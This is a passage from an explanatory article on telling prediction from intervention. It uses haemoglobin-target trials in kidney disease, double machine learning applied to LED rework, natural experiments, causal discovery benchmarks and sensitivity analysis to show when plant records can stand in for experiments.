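Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red cell production, which leaves many patients anaemic. Doctors treat them with manufactured versions of the hormone, such as epoetin, and adjust the dose to keep haemoglobin within a target range. Some studies instead use haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells, which is roughly three times the haemoglobin level in grams per decilitre (g/dl).

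In records of normal care, patients with higher haemoglobin levels were much less likely to die. I.M. Matters' *Effects of large ESA and iron doses vary with hematocrit level* (2010) describes data on American dialysis patients in which 2.1% of those with a haematocrit below 30% died each month, compared with 0.7% of those at 36% or above. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients did not remove the pattern. *The Korean Clinical Research Center for End-Stage Renal Disease Study* cites a cohort of 58,058 patients in which haemoglobin levels below 11.5 g/dl were associated with a higher risk of death after adjustment for inflammation, nutrition and drug doses. Among the Korean study's own 1,276 patients, there was no apparent survival advantage above 11 g/dl.

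Anyone who read the American figures as a response curve would aim for a haematocrit of at least 36%. Two large trials tested higher targets by random assignment. Besarab, Bolton and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values*, studied dialysis patients with heart disease. Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006), in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, ran the CHOIR trial in patients not yet on dialysis. Singh and colleagues expected the higher target to reduce deaths and cardiovascular complications, and noted that the evidence for this came largely from observational studies and small trials.

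| | Besarab and colleagues | CHOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,233 | 1,432 |
| Higher target | Haematocrit of 42% | Haemoglobin of 13.5 g/dl |
| Lower target | Haematocrit of 30% | Haemoglobin of 11.3 g/dl |
| Main outcome | Death or a first non-fatal heart attack | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure |
| Events with the higher target | 183 deaths and 19 heart attacks among 618 patients | 125 among 715 patients |
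| Events with the lower target | 150 deaths and 14 heart attacks among 615 patients | 97 among 717 patients |
| Relative risk with the higher target | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |

Both trials stopped early. CHOIR's monitoring board calculated that the chance of showing a benefit by the planned end was below 5%. Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both CHOIR groups. One weakness of CHOIR is that 38% of its patients left before the trial closed without having an event, although the numbers and reasons were similar in the two groups.

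The evidence of harm in the 1998 trial was stronger than its published interval suggests. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the article with a report filed with the US Food and Drug Administration in 1996. The published interval of 0.9 to 1.9 was a roughly 99.9% interval, which is much wider than the usual 95% interval. The higher target increased the risk of death by 27%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 54%.

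Coyne found a second problem, which closely resembles misreading a response curve. The 1998 article reported better physical function in patients who reached higher levels, but assigning patients to the higher target had not improved physical function (p = 0.88). The article had compared patients by the level they reached instead of the target they were assigned.

### How both patterns can be true

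In Besarab and colleagues' trial, mortality fell as haematocrit rose within each group, which is the observational pattern, but more patients died in the group assigned the higher target. According to *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009), none of the randomised trials had found that patients who reached a higher haemoglobin died more often than others in their group.

To see how this can happen, suppose half the patients respond well to the drug and half resist it because they are more seriously ill. The sicker patients end up with lower haemoglobin and die more often, whichever target they are given.

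| Patients | Lower target: level reached | Lower target: deaths | Higher target: level reached | Higher target: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 11 g/dl | 10% | 13.5 g/dl | 12% |
| Resistant | 10 g/dl | 30% | 11.5 g/dl | 38% |
| All | 10.5 g/dl | 20% | 12.5 g/dl | 25% |

In both groups, patients with more haemoglobin die less often because they were healthier to begin with, but raising the haemoglobin target increases deaths. A curve of death rate against haemoglobin, fitted to either group's records, would slope downwards, and a doctor who used it to choose a target would choose the higher, more harmful one.

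### A target is not a dose

The trials imposed a rule for adjusting the drug until the patient reached a target haemoglobin level, rather than the level itself, and many patients never reached the target. CHOIR's higher group had a target of 13.5 g/dl but averaged 12.6, and maintaining that level took 11,215 units of epoetin a week, compared with 6,276 in the lower group. The harm could have come from the extra haemoglobin, the extra drug or both.

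Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, tried to separate these explanations. High doses were associated with more deaths and complications, but among patients who reached their assigned target, those with the higher target had no detectable extra risk. The drug may have caused the harm, but doctors give the highest doses to the patients who respond least, and those patients may be sicker. Patients who reached the higher target of 13.5 g/dl were probably also healthier than those who reached the lower target of 11.3. CHOIR randomised the target, but not the dose or the level reached, so comparisons of doses or levels within the trial are as open to confounding as comparisons in hospital records. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* concludes that the mechanism remains unproven.

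A plant faces the same problem with a measured melt temperature, which it can reach in several ways. If a range for a measured quantity fails when the plant imposes it, the harm may come from how the plant reached that range rather than from the measured value itself.

The same goes for treatments that can raise haemoglobin. *Executive Summary of the KDIGO 2026 Clinical Practice Guideline* (Babitt, Berns and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial called PIVOTAL, in which dialysis patients on these drugs received intravenous iron, which the body needs to make red cells. Patients given higher doses before a shortage had better survival and fewer cardiovascular problems than those given lower doses in response to one. Iron has effects besides raising haemoglobin, so PIVOTAL does not show that more haemoglobin is good, but a plan to raise haemoglobin clearly needs to specify how.

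*Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients to imitate a trial that capped the dose of darbepoetin, a related drug, at 150 micrograms a week. A haemoglobin target of 10.5 to 12.5 g/dl gave about the same mortality over eight months as a target of 9.5 to 11.5 (hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.75 to 1.12). For a target of 12.5 to 14.5, the ratio was 0.95 before adjustment for differences between patients and 1.20 afterwards (interval 0.94 to 1.54). The adjustment moved the estimate towards the trial results, but the estimate is imprecise because only 8% of patients were still following the highest target after eight months.

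### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Other trials have found smaller or less certain effects. In CREATE, a European trial also from 2006, 19.3% of patients with the higher target had a cardiovascular event, compared with 15.6% of those with the lower one, according to NEJM Clinician. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Birnie and colleagues describe TREAT, a trial of 4,038 patients with diabetes in which the drug left the combined risk of death and cardiovascular events about the same but nearly doubled the risk of stroke.

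*Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2012) pooled 24 trials with 10,361 patients and found 10% higher mortality with high targets (interval 0% to 21%). *Hemoglobin targets for the anemia in patients with dialysis-dependent chronic kidney disease* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2018) looked only at dialysis patients and found 9% higher mortality (interval from a 7% decrease to a 27% increase). The size of the harm is therefore uncertain. But the trials clearly rule out a survival benefit from high targets anywhere near as large as the difference in the American records, where mortality at low hemoglobin levels was three times that at high levels.

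The trials compared high haemoglobin targets with moderate ones, so they do not show that treating anaemia has no benefit. Babitt and colleagues say the drugs modestly improve quality of life and reduce transfusions. Their guideline notes that "association does not prove causation" and advises doctors not to use the drugs to keep haemoglobin at 11.5 g/dl or above.

*Association between hemoglobin level and mortality in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis*, a study of more recent records from 265,779 Japanese patients (2019 to 2021), found a U-shaped curve instead. Mortality was 24% higher in patients below 9 g/dl and 19% higher in those at 13 g/dl or above than in those at 10 to 10.9 g/dl. That curve would have been a reason to avoid very high targets, but someone choosing a target from a single set of records cannot tell which kind of curve they have.

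### Machines built to compare prediction with intervention

Hospitals and factories can seldom observe and experiment on the same system at will. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two small computer-controlled devices built so that researchers can easily do both. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel where a coloured light source shines through two rotating polarisers onto sensors. A researcher can set 21 of the 32 variables in the wind tunnel and 32 of the 41 in the light tunnel, and the devices can take millions of measurements a day. The physics is well understood, and the team used randomised experiments to confirm which variables affect which.

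In one test, Gamella and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict a light sensor's reading. The simplest model used only the brightness levels of the red, green and blue light, which directly cause the reading. Others added variables that were associated with the reading but did not cause it. The team then changed the light source, the polarisers and the settings of other sensors, and measured each model's error again.

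The models with extra variables predicted better on data like the training data, but worse when the team changed those variables or something that affected them. The model with only direct causes was the most stable across all the changes. For example, a second sensor's reading helps predict the first sensor's reading while both work as usual, but adjusting the second sensor changes its reading without changing the light that reaches the first. The furnace example had the same conflict between accuracy on held-out records and accuracy under intervention, but these measurements came from a real device.

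Small changes could break a model. A neural network learned to infer the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from how air pressure changed after a short burst from a fan. It failed when the team increased the number of samples each barometer took per reading, even though this barely changed the data. Replacing a sensor at a plant could cause the same kind of failure, even if every process setting stays the same.

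The wind tunnel can also run under automatic control, with the computer adjusting the fans to keep the pressure constant. In this mode, the tunnel is a physical version of Shalizi's thermostat, and researchers can use it to check whether a method recovers a fan's effect when the controller's adjustments hide it.

These tests measured how well models predict sensor readings after a change, but did not use a model to choose a setting. Gamella and colleagues caution that success on the chambers may not carry over to more complex systems. A method's failure on the chambers is still informative, because they are far simpler than most plants.

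### When a biased curve still picks the right setting

The best argument for acting on predictions is that a good decision doesn't require accurate estimates of effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that a decision-maker only needs to rank the alternatives correctly. If a curve gives fault rates of 3% and 6% for two temperatures whose true rates are 8% and 9%, both figures are badly wrong, but an engineer who follows the curve still picks the better temperature. The semiconductor experiment fits this argument well because the model misestimated the size of the gains but identified the better machine in each tested pair.

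Biased records can lead to the right choice more often than an equally large experiment, provided the bias exaggerates the difference in the right direction. Suppose two temperatures have true fault rates of 10% and 12%, and the plant has 225 batches at each. Without bias, the better temperature has the lower recorded rate only about 75% of the time, because of random variation. If confounding widens the apparent gap from 2 points to 6, that figure rises to about 98%.

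The condition for a correct ranking is simple. Let e(x) be the error of the curve at setting x, meaning the curve's value minus the true fault rate under do(x). If setting A is truly better than setting B, the curve ranks them correctly whenever

e(A) − e(B) < true rate at B − true rate at A

So whether the curve ranks the two settings correctly depends on the difference between the two errors, not on the size of each. In the furnace example, the true rates are 12.5% at the low temperature and 25% at the high one, a gap of 12.5 points. When operators run 90% of clean batches hot, the errors are +6 points at the low temperature and −12 at the high one. They differ by 18 points, more than the true gap, so the ranking reverses. When operators run only 70% of clean batches hot, the errors are +3 and −6, a difference of 9 points, and the curve still ranks the low temperature correctly as better.

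Whether the ranking survives depends on the kind of bias:

| Kind of bias | Example | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same error at every setting | Inspectors wrongly reject an extra 3% of all batches | None |
| All differences shrunk by the same factor | A model that pulls every prediction part of the way to the average | None |
| Random error | Few batches at each temperature | Settings with similar fault rates often swap places |
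| Confounding | Operators keep dirty feed away from high temperatures | Reverses if the errors differ by more than the true gap |
| Mediator included as an input | Melt temperature in a model of the heater setpoint | Can reverse |

Rebalanced training data also belongs in this table. Rebalancing multiplies the odds of a fault by a constant, so it never changes the ranking of settings for a single batch, but it can change the ranking of their averages across batches. Suppose the plant makes equal numbers of dry and damp batches. Setting A has fault rates of 0.1% for dry batches and 5.9% for damp ones, and setting B has 2% for both. B is better, with an average fault rate of 2% compared with 3% for A. If rebalancing multiplies the odds by 100, the predictions for A become 9% and 86%, with an average of 48%, while both predictions for B become 67%. A then looks better on the partial dependence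 plot. Converting each prediction back to the plant's real odds before averaging avoids this.

### What a ranking can't decide

An operating range contains every setting where the fault rate is below a limit, so an engineer has to know the rate at each setting, not just how the settings rank. When 70% of clean batches are run hot, the furnace records rank the two temperatures correctly, but neither appears to meet the 15% limit, even though the low temperature would meet it if imposed. An error of the same size at every setting leaves the ranking unchanged but can move both ends of the range or make it disappear.

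A ranking also can't show whether a change is worth making, because the plant has to compare the size of the gain with the cost of reserving a machine or slowing a line. Senoner and colleagues' projection was less than half the measured effect. The underestimate did not matter at Hitachi ABB, where the rerouting created no new bottleneck, but it might have led a plant that had to buy another machine to reject the change.

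Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, studied how much a decision-maker loses by trusting predictions. Their main case is pricing, in which past prices and demand may share causes that nobody recorded. They derived limits on the gap between the decision a predictive method chooses and the best possible one, even when the data can't identify the best one. A simple version of such a limit follows from the errors above. If an engineer picks the setting x̂ where the curve is lowest, and x* is truly the best, then

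true rate at x̂ − true rate at x* ≤ e(x*) − e(x̂)

because the curve is at least as low at x̂ as at x*. For the furnace with 90% of clean batches run hot, this limits the loss to 18 points, and the actual loss is 12.5.

Bertsimas and Kallus also developed a statistical test of whether a predictive method's decision is as good as the best possible decision, and applied it to data on how a lender set interest rates. They concluded that predictive approaches can work well in practice, but with "some critical limitations".

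Relying on a ranking is difficult mainly because an engineer can't read the errors off the curve. To know that the errors at two settings differ by less than the true gap between those settings, the engineer needs to know something about how operators chose the settings and how strongly the hidden conditions affect faults, which is the knowledge that was missing in the first place. This knowledge is easier to get when a plant assigns batches to machines by availability than when operators react to every batch. Fernández-Loría and Provost say that their argument is not a case against randomised experiments.

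### Which trials get published

Published successes are a selected sample. A company has to agree to a trial, and it will usually try only suggestions its engineers find believable. The steel plant's recommendation, for example, contradicted what metallurgists knew. A plant that got worse results has little reason to tell its competitors or customers, and a journal may be less interested in a method that failed.

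Suppose 100 plants each impose a range suggested by a model, and half get better results. If 80% of the successes are published but only 10% of the failures are, readers will see 40 successes and 5 failures, for an apparent success rate of 89%. Medicine has stricter reporting rules than manufacturing, yet Coyne's comparison of the haemoglobin trial's two reports appeared 16 years after the company's report went to the regulator.

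Failures can also be selected for attention. The haemoglobin trials are well known partly because they overturned common practice, and few people remember a trial that confirmed what the records had suggested. The known cases show that imposing a suggested setting can succeed or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

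## Can causal analysis of the same records replace an experiment?

Causal analysis of the same records can replace an experiment in some plants, but the records alone can't show which ones. The analysis can estimate the effect of imposing a setting if the setting varied during normal production and the plant recorded everything that influenced both the choice of setting and the outcome.

### From a question to an estimate

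An analyst starts by writing the question as an intervention, because a question like "Does temperature matter?" is too vague. For example, p(fault | do(230 °C)) is the fault rate if every batch ran at a setpoint of 230 °C.

The next step is to draw a causal graph of the plant. The flowsheet shows where material and heat go, the control diagrams show which valve each controller moves, and operators can say what they look at before changing a setting. The graph should include conditions that nobody logged, such as the temperature setpoint missing from the steel plant's data. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

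The analyst then checks whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and an unlimited number of records would allow only one answer. If the plant recorded all the confounders, back-door adjustment gives that answer. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, set out several alternatives for cases with a hidden confounder. One is front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator m:

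p(y | do(x)) = sum over m of p(m | x) × [sum over x′ of p(y | m, x′) × p(x′)]

Suppose a heater setpoint affects faults only through the melt temperature, and operators choose the setpoint based on feed quality, which nobody records. The first factor describes how the setpoint changes the melt temperature. The bracket describes how the melt temperature changes faults among batches with the same setpoint, averaged over the setpoints. The method fails if poor feed also cools the melt, because feed quality then confounds the relation between melt temperature and faults.

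The analyst fits a model only after this check. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) fitted a separate model for each variable that has causes in the graph, using only its direct causes as inputs. To simulate imposing a setting, a program fixes the setting's value and feeds each model's prediction into the next along the arrows until it reaches the outcome.

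Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory with five variables: batch size, materials, number of workers, productivity and energy use. Each model learned from 8,000 batches and then predicted energy use if every batch had 300 units, or do(size = 300). The ordinary models used all the other variables as inputs and kept them at their recorded values. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of total energy use:

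| Model | Ordinary, normal batches | Graph-based, normal batches | Ordinary, do(size = 300) | Graph-based, do(size = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Additive model | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Neural network | 2.0% | 12.6% | 42.3% | 0.60% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 0.68% |
| XGBoost | 3.4% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 9.5% | 41.5% | 6.2% |

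Ordinary symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was one of the most accurate models on normal batches but the worst under the intervention. It relied on the number of workers, which rises and falls with batch size but does not affect energy use.

Zapata Gonzalez gave the graph-based models the true graph, which no real plant has, and did not test a wrong one. Even with the true graphs, these models did much worse on four standard benchmark datasets. Their median errors under intervention were 104% to 109%, compared with 112% to 116% for the ordinary models. Always predicting zero on the normalised scale would have given an error of 100%, so neither approach was useful on these datasets.

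### Feedback loops

A causal graph of this kind can't contain cycles, but feedback loops are common in plants. The temperature of a vessel affects how far a controller opens the coolant valve, and the valve affects the temperature. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each moment, which turns the loop into a chain. The temperature at 10:00 affects the valve at 10:01, which affects the temperature at 10:02.

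*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) uses this approach to simulate plants in which controllers and operators react after a delay. The approach needs records frequent enough to show the delay. If the database stores only half-hour averages, the valve and the temperature appear to change together, and the records don't show which changed first.

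In the unrolled graph, the temperature at 10:00 is a confounder for the valve's position at 10:01 but a mediator for its position at 9:59. To estimate the effect of holding the valve at one position all morning, an analyst has to adjust for the temperature as a confounder but not as a mediator. An ordinary regression can't do both, so the analyst has to model the process one step at a time. This problem doesn't arise if the plant fixes the setting before the batch starts and doesn't change it during the batch, because each batch then has only one decision.

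A chain still can't recover variation that the controller has removed. In Ziletti's simulated plants, a tighter controller moves more of the disturbance from the vessel temperature to the valve.

### Double machine learning

Once the analyst has a list of confounders, a common way to estimate the effect is double machine learning. It uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the setting, both from the confounders alone. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

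1. Divide the batches into several groups, often five.
2. For each group, train both models on the other groups.
3. Subtract the predictions from the recorded outcomes and settings. What remains, the residuals, is the part of each that the confounders don't explain.
4. Fit a straight line to the outcome residuals against the setting residuals. Its slope is the estimated effect.

The furnace example shows the arithmetic if we now assume that the plant recorded feed quality. We code the high temperature as 1 and the low temperature as 0. Operators ran 90% of clean batches hot, so the predicted setting for clean feed is 0.9, and a clean batch that ran hot has a residual of 0.1. The predicted fault rate is 9.5% for clean feed and 22% for dirty feed.

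| Batches | Number | Setting residual | Average fault residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, high | 900 | +0.1 | +0.5 points |
| Clean, low | 100 | −0.9 | −4.5 points |
| Dirty, high | 100 | +0.9 | +18 points |
| Dirty, low | 900 | −0.1 | −2 points |

The slope is the sum of the products of the two residuals divided by the sum of the squared setting residuals, or 22.5/180 = 0.125. The high temperature therefore adds 12.5 percentage points to the fault rate, which is the true effect, whereas the raw records show a fall of 5.5 points.

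The estimate depends most on the batches where operators departed from their usual rule. The 200 clean batches that ran cool and dirty batches that ran hot supply 90% of each sum. If operators had followed the rule perfectly, every setting residual would be zero and the slope could not be calculated.

Using two models protects against a common failure of machine learning, in which a single model trained to predict faults gives a confounder too little weight and attributes some of the confounder's effect to the setting. With two models, the bias depends roughly on the product of their errors, so modest errors in both produce only a small bias. Training each model on other groups prevents it from memorising the batches it predicts.

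The straight-line version gives most weight to the kinds of batches whose setting varied most, so its slope is not always the average effect over all batches. For a yes-or-no decision, a more flexible version starts from the predicted difference for each batch and adds a correction:

effect score = g(1, c) − g(0, c) + A × [Y − g(1, c)] / m(c) − (1 − A) × [Y − g(0, c)] / [1 − m(c)]

Here A is 1 if the plant took the action and 0 otherwise, Y is the outcome, g(1, c) and g(0, c) are the predicted outcomes with and without the action under conditions c, and m(c) is the predicted probability of taking it. The correction is the error in the predicted outcome for the decision the plant actually made, scaled up when that decision was unusual for those conditions. The average score estimates the average effect of the action, and it is correct in large samples if either g or m is correct.

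None of this corrects for a confounder that the plant did not record. Double machine learning would give the same misleading fall of 5.5 points if applied to the furnace records without feed quality.

### Settings on a continuous scale

To choose an operating range, an engineer needs a dose-response curve, which gives the outcome at each imposed value. A single slope is not enough, because if faults are lowest at 230 °C and rise equally on both sides, a straight line through the data may be flat.

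One way to estimate the effect of imposing setting x is to use the generalised propensity score, r(x, c), which is the probability density of setting x among batches with conditions c. Weighting each batch near x by 1/r(x, c) makes the mix of conditions among those batches match the mix across the whole plant.

Suppose half the batches have dry resin and half have damp resin. Operators run dry resin at around 225 °C and damp resin at around 240 °C, and both temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 °C. About 82% of the batches run at 235 °C are then damp. If 12% of damp batches and 2% of dry ones are faulty at that temperature, the recorded fault rate is 10.2%. The weights are about 4.5 times as large for dry batches as for damp ones, which brings the estimate to 7%, the fault rate if every batch ran at 235 °C.

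At 245 °C, the same formula weights each dry batch about 1,800 times as heavily as each damp one, so the estimate there depends almost entirely on a few dry batches, if there are any. Very large weights are therefore a sign that the curve has reached the edge of the support. An analyst should end the curve there rather than cap the weights and continue.

### Reworking LEDs

The semiconductor company ams Osram applied double machine learning to a decision at its LED plant. White LEDs start out blue, and a sprayed layer of phosphor shifts their colour. The plant sprays chips in panels of 784, then measures the colour at 36 positions on each panel. An operator sees the panel's average colour and the number of invalid measurements, and decides whether to spray another layer. An extra layer can rescue a panel that is still too blue, but the plant cannot remove a layer if the colour has shifted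 too far. The outcome is the yield, the share of chips with the right colour at the final test.

*Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2024) analyses records of panels of one product. It adjusts for colour, the obvious confounder, and for the number of panels in the shift, since a busy operator may skip the rework or do it badly. Of the 69,046 panels recorded, it excludes those for which the decision was obvious, because nearly all of them received the same treatment, leaving 47,582.

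| Estimate | Effect of rework on yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked panels compared with others, no adjustment | −5.8 points | −7.8 to −3.9 |
| Average effect over all panels, adjusted | +0.9 points | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| Average effect on the panels that operators reworked, adjusted | +4.2 points | +3.0 to +5.3 |

Operators choose the worst panels for rework, so rework appears to damage panels unless the analysis adjusts for that choice. The adjusted estimates show that rework helps those panels a lot and the average panel only slightly.

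Schwarz and colleagues then used 70% of the data to learn rules for when to rework, and the other 30% to estimate how well the rules would do. Their main result is a 2% to 3% gain in yield compared with reworking nothing. By the same measure, the operators' own decisions already gained about 0.7 points. The simplest rule, which used only average colour, would gain 3.1 points if rework cost nothing, about 2.3 points more than existing practice. The gain applies only to the roughly two-thirds of panels they kept.

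*Causally Learning an Optimal Rework Policy*, an earlier analysis from the same project by Schacht, Klaassen and colleagues, found a smaller improvement. Its rules would add 2.4 to 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the operators. The rules would rework 24% to 47% of panels, compared with the actual 21%, so part of the gain comes from doing more rework, and a busy line may not have the capacity for that.

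Neither team reported running its policy on the live line. Schwarz and colleagues recommend putting a colour-based rule into production, but the 2% to 3% is an estimate from past panels. Setting aside 30% of the records does not guard against a hidden confounder.

To address that risk, they calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. To reduce the estimated value of the simplest rule to zero, it would have to explain about 12% of the remaining variation in yield and be equally informative about the rework decision. About 9% would make the value statistically insignificant. They also left out recorded confounders one at a time to see how much the results changed. Leaving out workload changed the value of the simplest rule by only 0.4 points but changed the average effect of rework by 0.7 points, most of the 0.9-point estimate, so the evidence for the rule is stronger than for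 the average effect.

The causal assumptions are unusually believable here because the analysts knew what the operators saw. The display showed an average colour and a count, and both were in the data. When furnace operators judge feed by looking at it, there is no record of what they saw.

### Changes made for unrelated reasons

Sometimes a plant changes a setting for reasons unrelated to the batches. Such a change is a natural experiment, and it can show the effect of the setting even if important confounders were not recorded.

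| Event | Comparison | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The plant sends batches to whichever machine is free | Fault rates by machine | Nobody sends difficult batches to a favourite machine |
| The plant changes supplier for commercial reasons | Fault rates before and after | Nothing else that affects faults changed at the same time |
| The plant moves a setpoint to save energy or after recalibrating a sensor | Fault rates before and after, ideally alongside a line that did not change | Both lines would otherwise have followed the same trend |
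| A strict rule sends batches above a cut-off for treatment | Batches just above and just below the cut-off | Nobody nudges measurements across the line, and nothing else changes there |

A supplier change shows the effect of switching material but is a poor guide to the effect of temperature. If the recipe also raises the temperature for the new material, the fault rate reflects both changes.

The comparison at a cut-off is called regression discontinuity. Schacht and colleagues suggest introducing a strict colour cut-off for LED rework, partly so that the plant could later measure the real effect this way. The method would estimate the effect only for panels near the cut-off, and that estimate is useful for deciding whether to move the cut-off a little.

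An event that only nudges operators towards one setting can serve as an instrument. Suppose the furnace plant asks for fewer hot batches when electricity is expensive, and the share of hot batches falls from 50% to 30%. The operators move 400 of every 1,000 hot batches to the low temperature, without regard to feed, so 360 of the 400 are clean. Over 2,000 batches, this prevents 26 faults, and the fault rate falls from 15.75% to 14.45%. The estimated effect of the high temperature is the change in the fault rate divided by the change in the share of hot batches:

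1.3 points / 0.20 = 6.5 points

The estimate now has the right sign, even though nobody recorded feed quality. But 6.5 points is the effect among batches whose setting operators changed because of the price, and most of those were clean. Running every batch hot rather than cool would add 12.5 points.

Jung and colleagues list the conditions an instrument must meet. Here, the electricity price must change the temperature, be unrelated to feed quality, affect faults only through the temperature, and never lead operators to run a batch hot that they would otherwise have run cool. The third condition is often the hardest to defend. If the plant also slows the line when electricity is expensive, the estimated effect of temperature will include the effect of the slower line.

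### Software that looks for the graph

Drawing a graph of a large plant takes experts a lot of time, so researchers have developed causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer the graph from the data. These algorithms use evidence such as which variables change first and which remain related after adjusting for others.

Ziletti tested eight methods on 1,190 simulated batch plants, ten for each of 119 configurations. A typical plant had 20 recorded variables, one to four of which directly affected the target, such as product quality. The methods had to identify these direct causes from the measurements, without a causal graph. The hardest configurations combined a weak signal with strong confounding, strong links between variables, and causes that affected the target only in combination.

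| Method | Top choice correct, all plants | Top choice correct, hardest plants | Selections correct, all plants | No selection, hardest plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 13% | 13% | |
| Correlation | 64% | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| Granger causality | 79% | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| PCMCI+ | 78% | 41% | 69% | 31% |
| SpaceTime | 63% | 41% | 74% | 13% |
| Double machine learning | 67% | 19% | 72% | 67% |

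Granger causality tests whether a variable's past helps to predict the target, and PCMCI+ also tests whether the relation remains when other variables are held fixed. Correlation selected about 17 variables per plant, nearly all of them, so its list was little better than a random one. PCMCI+ and double machine learning usually selected two or three variables, but often none in hard cases. An empty list is less dangerous than a wrong one, but it leaves the engineer with no candidate variables.

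Real plants may be harder for these methods than the scores suggest. In the simulator's core design, a hidden confounder affects the target only through a recorded direct cause, so the design excludes cases such as a furnace whose unrecorded feed quality affects both the temperature and the faults. Measurement error alone lowered the share of PCMCI+'s selections that were correct from 79% to 47%. The scoring also counts indirect causes as wrong, although a setpoint that works through a measured temperature is what an engineer can change. Finding a cause doesn't give an operating range, which depends on the size and shape of the effect.

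For now, these algorithms are most useful for questioning a graph that engineers have drawn. If an algorithm finds an arrow that the engineers left out, that arrow is worth discussing.

### Pretrained causal estimators

A newer approach trains one large model on millions of simulated systems and then applies it to any table of records. For each training example, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, generate a random causal system, simulate ordinary records from it, then impose a setting and simulate the results. The model learns to predict these results from the ordinary records. After training, it needs no causal graph or further fitting.

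Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six types of simulated system, with 100 datasets of each. It predicted the effects of interventions significantly better than ordinary regression models, and about as well as methods that had been given the true causal graph. In one type, a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to identify, and Do-PFN's predictions were suitably uncertain. Do-PFN handles only settings with two values, and most of its tests used simulated systems like those it had trained on.

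Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, trained a similar model only on systems without hidden confounders. The model had the best average rank for estimating individual effects across 310 tasks from three standard benchmarks. It accepts only a finite set of treatments, so an engineer would have to divide a temperature scale into bands. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows, this kind of estimate converges to the true effect only if the effect is identifiable.

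*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about the whole approach. Without feed quality, the furnace records fit opposite effects of heat equally well. A pretrained model's answer would therefore depend on how common each effect was in its training simulations, which are not evidence about this furnace.

Jung and colleagues compared these models on 40 simulated systems, changing only which variables the models could see. No pretrained causal model was best throughout, and hiding a confounder raised most models' errors sharply. They also ran tests on partly real data in which the recorded variables include all the confounders. The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated individual effects, with the two job-training datasets in millions:

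| Method | ACIC 2016 | Job training (PSID) | Job training (CPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 3.2 | 44 | 11 |
| Do-PFN | 31.5 | 373 | 81 |
| CausalFM | 23.6 | 423 | 86 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust estimator | 1.2 | 43 | 15 |

CausalFM is another pretrained causal model. TabPFN is a pretrained model for ordinary prediction. The last row uses it for the prediction steps of a standard causal method similar to the one in the LED study. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) also found practical advantages in using TabPFN this way. This combination also helps a plant because an engineer must name the confounders, so colleagues can challenge the list.

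### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis turns the worry about hidden confounders into a number. In the furnace records, 18.5% of cool batches and 13% of hot ones were faulty, a risk ratio of 18.5/13 = 1.42 in favour of the high temperature. The E-value is the weakest association that a hidden factor would need, with both the setting and the fault, to explain this ratio away completely:

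E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)] = 1.42 + √(1.42 × 0.42) ≈ 2.2

So a hidden factor that was 2.2 times as common among cool batches as among hot ones, and that multiplied the risk of a fault by 2.2, could produce the whole difference. Feed quality is far stronger than that. Dirty feed made up 90% of cool batches and 10% of hot ones, a ratio of 9, and it multiplied the fault rate by 4. The most that two such associations can distort a risk ratio is

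(9 × 4) / (9 + 4 − 1) = 3

Dividing 1.42 by 3 gives 0.47, so the true ratio could be as low as that. It is actually 12.5/25 = 0.5.

Plant operators choose settings in response to the feed, which can easily produce a ratio of 9, so an E-value of 2.2 is less reassuring here than in a field where such strong factors are rare. An operating range can also fail without a reversal. If a factor distorted the recorded fault rate of 13% at the high temperature by only 15/13 = 1.15, the true rate would be at the 15% limit, and two associations of about 1.6 are enough to cause that distortion.

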